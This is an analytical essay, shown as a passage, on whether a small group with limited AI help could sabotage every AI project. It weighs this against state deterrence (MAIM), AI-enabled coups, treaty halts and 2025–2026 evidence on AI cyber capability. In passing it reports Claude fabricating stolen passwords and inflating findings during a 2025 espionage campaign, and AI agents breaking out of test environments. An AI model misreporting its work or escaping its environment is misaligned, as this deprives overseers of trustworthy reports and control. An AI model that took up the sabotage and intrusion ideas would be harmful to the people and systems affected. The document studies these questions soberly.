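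People with limited AI help would be in a weaker position than any of these teams, since their AI couldn't protect them from anyone. Their best hope would be to stay anonymous. But if they anonymously attacked the AI projects of rival powers, each government might blame the other and retaliate. Staying anonymous would also prevent them from explaining what they had done or negotiating about what should happen next.

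An attack could still have a lasting effect if it changed what governments wanted. One reader who replied to Critch noted that a shock like COVID-19 doesn't make officials wiser but can change their priorities, so they may suddenly listen to people who have prepared proposals in advance. Governments that had just lost their AI industries to sabotage might decide that the technology was too dangerous, but it seems at least as likely that they would blame the saboteurs and rebuild under military protection.

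### Pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg's post *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes a group that has no rivals left but hurries anyway, because one of its factions expects to lose influence if it waits.

Cederborg worries that they would give a powerful AI a goal without first working out what would happen if the AI achieved it. He thinks hardly anyone is working on this kind of analysis. His main example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Under that version, people who want to hurt others would get far more influence than anyone else, and he thinks the result could be much worse than extinction. The proposal was fairly well known, yet nobody noticed the flaw for years.

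The winners might be very good at building AI that does what they tell it to and still miss a flaw like this. Cederborg compares building such AI to putting a man on the moon, and finding the flaw to predicting how the moon programme will change society. In his scenario the winners have also made themselves more intelligent, but even with this enhancement, the best member of a small group may be worse at finding hidden flaws than the best of several billion ordinary people.

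His argument also applies to acting with permission. In a follow-up comment, he imagined the United Nations Security Council authorising the limited AI and voters around the world choosing its successor's goal. The voters are short of time and pick a goal that seems harmless. The new AI makes people very happy and gently persuades them to have fewer descendants, and after a few dozen generations nobody is left.

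Wentworth objected to the original title of Cederborg's post, which said that a pivotal act might not buy much time. He argued that an act that doesn't buy ample time is, by definition, not pivotal. Another reader disagreed, citing Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers. Cederborg changed the title anyway, because it implied that shutting down the other projects had been a good thing, and he had meant to leave that open.

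The problem he describes would affect a laboratory that had stopped its rivals and still had its own AI. A small group with no AI project would be less tempted to launch an AI too early. It would also have no say in how others used the time it gained.

### The law

A cyber operation of this kind would be a crime in most countries. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which countries began signing in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw entering a computer system without permission, damaging or deleting other people's data, seriously hindering a system from working, and helping someone do any of these. More than 75 countries have joined, including the United States, Britain and Japan. China and Russia haven't, but both have their own laws against hacking. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act allows a life sentence for an unauthorised act that seriously damages national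 security.

The threat of prison may not deter people who believe that everyone is about to die. Yudkowsky, who believes something close to that, nevertheless argued in a 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, that unlawful violence couldn't prevent extinction. He argued that if the head of one AI laboratory changed his mind and tried to close it, his employers would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He added that movements that give up their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, and then fail.

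He wants governments to ban further progress towards superintelligence everywhere, and accepts that this might require military force. He distinguishes this from individual violence because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the penalty. An attack by an unknown group gives them no such chance, and he thinks they would be right to fear it.

Most of his examples involve an attack on one person, company or data centre. Some of his argument wouldn't apply to an operation that reached every project at once, since no untouched rival would be left to buy the spare chips. But the operation would still fail his requirement that a ban work everywhere and keep working, because the group would have no lawful power to stop anyone from starting again.

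## 2025 to 2026: state sabotage and agreed limits as alternatives

Unlike private saboteurs, governments can lawfully forbid AI projects at home and threaten those abroad. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers will make such threats anyway and should learn to make them safely. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state deters the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it.

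### How mutual sabotage is meant to work

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. The rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use the AI peacefully, and they would suffer too if it lost control of the AI.

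In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A country only a few months ahead might then leave everyone else far behind.

A government that feared a rival's AI project would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the least severe step gives the rival a chance to back down.

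The threat is meant to deter because nobody wants to spend heavily on a project that will fail before completion. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry it out. The largest AI projects need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money it would rather spend on research.

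All this assumes that states can see what their rivals are building. At first they would rely on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will then persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks on suspicion alone. They expect the standoff to hold for some years, rather than decades, until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

### How this differs from a pivotal act

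In its appendix, *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts MAIM with a pivotal act. MAIM differs in four main ways from the version of a pivotal act considered here, in which people with limited AI help act through computer networks.

| | MAIM | Pivotal act with limited AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Great powers, each threatening the others | A small group that asks nobody |
| Secrecy | The threat must be known, though single attacks may be covert | The plan must stay secret until it has worked |
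| Duration | Some years, for as long as each side can still hurt the other's projects | Long enough for researchers to solve alignment or governments to agree |
| Need for advanced AI | None in principle, since states have specialists, spies and missiles | Enough help to make up for the group's lack of people and money |

Secrecy is the most important difference. A threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out, because the other side knows what to stop doing. But a secret group can't bargain, so it can succeed only if its attack works.

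If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about security, governments could disrupt large AI projects today without help from AI. That supports part of the claim under study, but only for attackers with thousands of staff and legal protection at home, and only for disruption rather than lasting prevention.

MAIM also has a different goal. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming, because theft narrows the gap between the two states. This makes sense for a government that fears domination, but for someone who fears unsafe AI, the theft only creates a second dangerous project.

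The two ideas also interfere with each other. If governments expect their rivals to sabotage AI projects, they will probably blame a rival for an anonymous attack by a small group. The victim may then escalate the conflict with a country that had no part in the attack.

MAIM also requires AI projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale.

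If AI projects raised their security only to RAND's level 4, great powers could in principle still sabotage each other's projects, while a small group could not get in. But RAND's levels measure protection against theft rather than sabotage, and few companies are likely to stop at exactly the right level.

### What rivals can see

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work are missing or doubtful for MAIM. A nuclear launch is sudden and unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and usually knows who is responsible. AI progress is gradual. If the United States trains slightly larger models every few months, a pattern strategists call salami slicing, no single step gives China an obvious reason to attack.

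A rival may not detect small advances in AI development, because developers could spread their work over many sites or hide it underground. Even if spies find a data centre, they may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a finished model can become much more capable with further training or better tools. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance. MIRI published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves, but it draws on standard deterrence theory, in which a threat needs a "red line" that the other side can't avoid crossing and that the threatening side can monitor.

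The essay also calls the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, they would have to threaten something they can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that is blackmail, which states usually resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thousands of AIs doing research without people is a clear enough red line. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. The MIRI essay calls this red line the latest possible moment to react, and notes that others expect a much faster process. A state that waits for the recursion is therefore relying on the slower forecast being right.

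Their better reply is that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how severe the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could also clarify their red lines in talks, or use the early steps of the ladder to show the other side that it has gone too far.

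Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. The risk of sabotage may well be enough to discourage the victim. But anonymous early attacks can't serve as messages, because a laboratory that doesn't know who damaged its computers doesn't know whose demands to meet. It might even mistake the damage for an accident.

### Delay, denial and punishment

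The critics also doubt that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. The MIRI essay points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. An attack on the hardware would be as hard to spread to every machine as the cyber operation discussed earlier, and some owners might turn off the power in time. The essay also cites the limited damage that Stuxnet did.

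Its author had also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies of an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls the games a limited sample, and their outcomes mostly reflect what the players and organisers already believe about sabotage.

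Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter anyone. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, pressed this point in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a government loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. It might therefore as well carry on and hope to keep the programme.

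Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 units and the project costs 5. Rivals are certain to attack the project, and the attack has a 90% chance of stopping it. The government can still expect to gain 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 units, so it goes ahead. If the rivals also do 10 units of damage to something else, the government can expect to lose 5 units and is better off stopping.

Deterrence theory distinguishes denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the actor even if the action succeeds. The calculation shows why the MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will shift from denial towards punishment, which is more likely to start a war. It also shows why the stakes matter so much, since a government that values winning at 300 units would expect a gain of 15 even with the punishment.

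Real governments don't calculate like this, and many dislike risk. The MIRI essay says leaders might avoid a project with a 90% chance of failure even if the expected gain is positive. But fear of a rival can also lead them to take risks.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be worth having even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, everyone would at least know its intentions. These gains would help a government manage a race, but a pivotal act has to stop unsafe AI from being built.

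Sabotage could also work without destroying much, by making owners distrust their own models. Delaney suggests that China might plant trojans, meaning malicious code hidden in software, in American training runs, or just claim that it had. The United States would still have its models but might not dare to use them for anything military. Backups wouldn't help if the owner didn't know which copies were clean. The threat of trojans would do less to stop a careless company that was willing to ignore it.

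### The risk of war

The sabotage might itself be easy to deter. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to accept that risk to disable an American AI project, and its leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines work, but if it deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres.

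Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack early even if no one had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They think MAIM makes these pressures more predictable. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence.

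They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway. But governments may be less likely to act on it while they consider an attack on a foreign data centre unthinkable, and adopting MAIM would mean giving up that view.

Delaney estimated how likely the whole argument is to hold, using China and the United States as his example. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thought it 60% likely that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he thought it 60% likely that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%.

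He describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. His definition of the second step already includes that delay, however, so his figures imply a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the United States also gives way. Both are one person's guesses, but they show that even someone who takes state sabotage seriously expects many of the delays it causes to end in renewed racing or war.

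Whether a delay is worth the risk of war depends on what people do with the time. Suppose MAIM brings a 10% chance of a war so bad that it counts as a total loss. If racing ahead gives a 50% chance of solving alignment, a slowdown has to raise that chance to about 56% to break even. If racing gives only a 10% chance, the slowdown has to raise it to about 11%. Pessimists about alignment will therefore accept a greater risk of war for a small gain, much as they did in the argument over unilateral acts. The calculation leaves out how much people mind sharing the future with China, which Delaney also considers.

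Mazarr and Mueller, two of the RAND critics, have also proposed ways to make losing the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and more resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's success with AGI. If that worked, governments would have less reason to race or to sabotage each other, but it would do less about the danger from an AI that nobody controls.

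### When a protective act looks like a coup

Some of the same capabilities would help a group that wanted to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Past attempts needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused, but AI could do their work instead.

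The researchers describe three dangers. Leaders could replace people with AIs that obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks like designing weapons, planning strategy or cyber operations.

The third danger comes closest to a pivotal act. A group that could break into every well-defended AI company in the world could probably break into many other places too. It would no doubt say that it only wanted to protect humanity, but many people planning a coup would say the same, some of them sincerely.

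Outsiders can't check the group's motives, so they would have to judge it by what it could do and what it gave up. If it stopped its rivals' AI projects and kept its own, it would have made the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to prevent. A group with no AI project, whose tools could disable certain machines but not control them, would be less alarming, especially if it then handed over its tools and answered to a court.

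This test conflicts with lasting success, because somebody has to stop new projects from starting, and a group that gives up its power can't. If the group keeps that power for decades over everyone who owns the right kind of computer, it governs them in that respect, whatever it intended. It could avoid this dilemma only if a legitimate government took over the job soon afterwards.

If the AI is too weak to replace people, the group needs many human specialists, and any of them can refuse, leave or go to the police. This protects the public against a coup, but also makes a secret operation harder to carry out.

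The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* would also hinder the group. They include AI models that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and rules against limiting the strongest capabilities to a few people. Making an exception for well-meaning conspirators would render a safeguard useless, because every conspirator would claim to mean well.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act began, now wants governments to end the period of acute risk from AI. In 2017 it had expected a small, aligned AGI to do this. By 2023 Yudkowsky was arguing in *Time* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. The MIRI essay on MAIM quotes his demand that the moratorium's members "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research.

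In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for the general public, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban backed by force, and they want governments to keep powerful AI chips where inspectors can monitor them.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI governance researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) set out the technical measures governments would need to halt dangerous AI together. They advise governments to consider building this capability in advance, so that a halt is possible if governments later decide to call one.

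Scher, Abecassis and colleagues followed with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations easier to hide. People could keep using today's AI. The researchers admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and that new ways of building AI could weaken it.

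Saboteurs have to get past each project's defences, find its backups and return when it recovers. Inspectors admitted with the owner's agreement don't have to do any of this, and they can come back every month. Only countries that refuse the agreement have to be forced. The treaty therefore needs far less AI than a cyber operation would, but far more political work.

An agreed limit still resembles MAIM more than its supporters' rhetoric suggests, because both rely on a threat against anyone who builds the prohibited AI. They differ over when to act. The essay on MAIM proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the large data centres that collect them, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure progress towards superintelligence. People would also lose some of the benefits of more advanced AI under this earlier limit.

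Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. They think deterrence would give governments the strong reason they need to build a system of inspections. A MIRI supporter could accept that and still object to letting AI advance close to a recursion in the meantime.

### The 2026 steps towards agreed pacing

Several companies and governments moved towards slowing the AI race in 2026, after incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, but none agreed to a halt. Two months after the July petition by AI company employees, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating worldwide.

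Anthropic committed to the first of these steps on its own. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could supply some of the visibility that MAIM's critics find missing, if foreign governments trusted the evaluators' reports. The other two steps need competitors to agree. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

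On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary promise to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures may make an individual company more careful, but they don't limit how capable its models can become, and a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty.

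The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks fall far short of inspections, and MIRI's draft treaty would require the two countries to agree on much more.

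The incident channel could still be useful quite soon. If an important data centre failed without warning, one government could ask the other whether it was responsible before deciding how to respond. The answer might be a lie, but the exchange would give both sides a chance to consider that the culprit was a criminal gang, an escaped AI or a few people who believed they were preventing a catastrophe.

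## 2025 to 2026: how much AI adds to human cyber capability

A few people trying to prevent a catastrophe would need AI help that makes up for the thousands of specialists a government employs. The main public tests of AI cyber ability in 2025 and 2026 measured how far a model gets without human help, not how much it adds to what people can do. A model that can carry out an operation alone can probably also help people with one, so high scores support the idea that AI could give a small group enough capability. But a model that does all the work is an autonomous system, so the same scores make it harder to argue that limited assistance would be enough.

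### A simulated company network

AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos, started with short exercises in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests one skill, and a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

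For this reason the institute also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

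A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the difference, and so could a small improvement in the model's success rate at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the chance of success at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI limited its conclusion to poorly secured networks that the model could already access. Detection matters a lot when most attempts fail. An attacker who succeeds three times in ten and can keep trying will get in eventually. But if half the failed attempts alert an owner who then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in falls to 46%.

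An attacker can also get better results by paying for more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing a model could use on an attempt by the same factor, the model got further through the attack by a roughly constant amount. They found no point at which these gains stopped.

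### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

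These figures are approximate. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the others. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests couldn't show its limit. This happened even though AISI had capped the amount of text a model could process on each task, because without the cap the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to measure their limits. However, the trend up to February doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving any one out gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months.

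The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says the latest models are in line with long-term trends rather than a break from them. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that correctly predicted roughly how much scores on a software engineering test would rise in a year. But writing software is a different skill from breaking into it, and AISI's cyber results exceeded its earlier trends. Even if the Forum is right, capabilities that double every few months soon reach levels that defenders haven't planned for.

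Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a different doubt, that Anthropic was exaggerating. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it isn't evidence that Mythos is weak, since two companies may have reached a dangerous ability at about the same time.

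### Zero Energy

AISI answered some of the criticism of its easier ranges with a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research. It spent five months building and securing the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country's organisations on defence, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has no planted route, unlike The Last Ones, where the designers had left one for the model to find.

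The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
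| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports a much faster run, which took five hours and cost about $50, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for a lot longer.

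A model that succeeds twelve times in a row may still fail on later attempts, since one with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of twelve straight successes.

Several features made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Its machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which let the models start closer to their goal than it had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI admitting that the models began, in effect, with the network's outer defences already breached.

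AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might do better with a larger budget, better tools or a human guiding them, so the test may understate their ability. It may still overstate the danger to a company whose security team is watching.

Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, took much the same view. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he warned that the result does not prove AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

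### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model's cyber ability as "High" if the model removes obstacles that keep attackers from operating on a large scale. The higher rating, "Critical", applies if the model can find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The dangers the framework mentions include catastrophes caused by unilateral actors.

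In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. According to Constantin, AISI thought its Zero Energy results supported both ratings.

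Zero Energy fits the second route to the rating well, because the models had one goal and a hardened target, and they devised new techniques to reach that goal. The test can't establish the first route, because it used a single simulated network and the definition requires many real systems. Both routes concern what a model does without people. Operators could limit a Critical model's permissions so that it only answers questions, but it would not be the weak, narrow helper that the claim describes, and a person following its advice would still have to trust it.

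### People with and without AI

The direct way to measure uplift is to give an AI to some people and not to others, then compare how they do on the same task. AISI didn't do this with Zero Energy, so its results don't measure how much either Astra model would add to a human attacker's ability.

Meta published an early comparison of this kind in 2024, as part of a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 3. Sixty-two Meta employees, about half of them specialists in attacking computer systems, worked on hacking exercises with and without the company's Llama 3 model. The model didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Llama 3 was far weaker than the models of 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that knows a lot about security will make people better at it.

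People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may now speed programmers up, but a group that planned an operation around its own impression of a large speed-up could still be badly wrong.

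Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It concluded that the more dangerous users now differ from the others in orchestration, meaning how they organise AI systems and tools to carry out many steps of an attack, rather than in technical skill. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers. If the finding is right, the people who get the most from AI do so by handing it long stretches of work, which goes beyond limited assistance.

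### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code programming tool to spy on organisations in several countries. It blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first reported large-scale espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely. Booz Allen, a consultancy, sells cyber services to the American government, and its report urges the government to spend more on them.

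The campaign is the best known example of people directing an AI in a real operation. By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases, up to four according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

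If Claude's share took the attackers no time, each person could do between five and ten times as much work as before. The fifty specialists in the earlier example needed to become six times as productive, so this might be enough. But Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. If people did 20% of the work themselves and spent another 10% of the original time on checking, each would be only a little over three times as productive.

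Outside specialists doubted the account and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces other defenders would need to confirm it or look for the same attackers. Ars Technica quoted Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who didn't believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Others suspected that Anthropic was advertising its product's abilities. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because quick, routine requests may make up most of the activity without being most of what a skilled team contributes.

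Even on Anthropic's account, the campaign is a poor model for a pivotal act. A spy agency can be satisfied with four successes in thirty because each one brings in secrets, but a group trying to stop all dangerous AI projects would have to succeed against every one. The spies also needed only to copy information, while saboteurs would have to do damage that the victims couldn't repair quickly. On the other hand, the attackers used a model from 2025, and newer models have done much better on AISI's tests.

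### Attacks in late 2026

More recent attacks suggest that AI mostly strengthens abilities people already have. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations from September 2026. The attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools, and the system plans steps, examines the results and tries again. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC found that the attackers exploited known weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had, however, become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

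A group that lacks only staff could benefit a great deal from a tool like this. But a tool that repeatedly tries known weaknesses works best against organisations that have neglected their security, so it would not be enough for an operation that must reach specific companies with careful security.

According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more such attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since victims and officials now look for signs of AI.

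One of the November attacks disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the investigation wasn't finished. Benefits and pensions continued as normal. A pivotal act would have to overcome this kind of resilience, where an organisation keeps doing its most important job even after attackers get past some of its defences.

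### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders also gain from AI, and their task is easier in one respect because they can examine their own systems openly. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers used current models to find and fix real faults in the setup of their own research platform within two weeks.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave companies early access to Mythos, is much larger, at more than $100 million according to Epoch AI. It aims to secure the world's most critical software, including the widely shared programs that the proposed cyber operation relies on. If it succeeds, a single flaw is less likely to give an attacker access to many AI projects at once.

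DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge shows that AI can also repair software flaws. In the competition's final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and patched 43. DARPA said the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

But after a patch is written, the program's maintainers have to check that it works and doesn't break anything else, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install it. A hospital, for example, may have to wait until it can switch off a machine. In the meantime, attackers can learn from the published patch that the flaw exists.

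AI may make this problem worse for a while by finding more flaws. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws appear faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record. As an invented example, suppose AI reveals 1,000 flaws a month in an organisation's software and its staff can fix 600. After a year, 4,800 remain. If AI then helps the staff fix 1,400 a month while new flaws keep appearing at the same rate, clearing the backlog takes another year. In this way, the same tools could favour attackers one year and defenders the next.

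Haigh urges British organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days, watch for intruders continuously and keep tested backups. Help Net Security notes that this advice largely repeats what other agencies already recommend, which suggests that the hard part is getting organisations to follow it.

### Models that anyone can download

The companies that make the strongest models can block dangerous requests, monitor use and ban users. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run in private, so a group planning a crime would have reason to prefer them. In an assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected most groups outside the leading states to rely on commercial or open-source models for extra capability.

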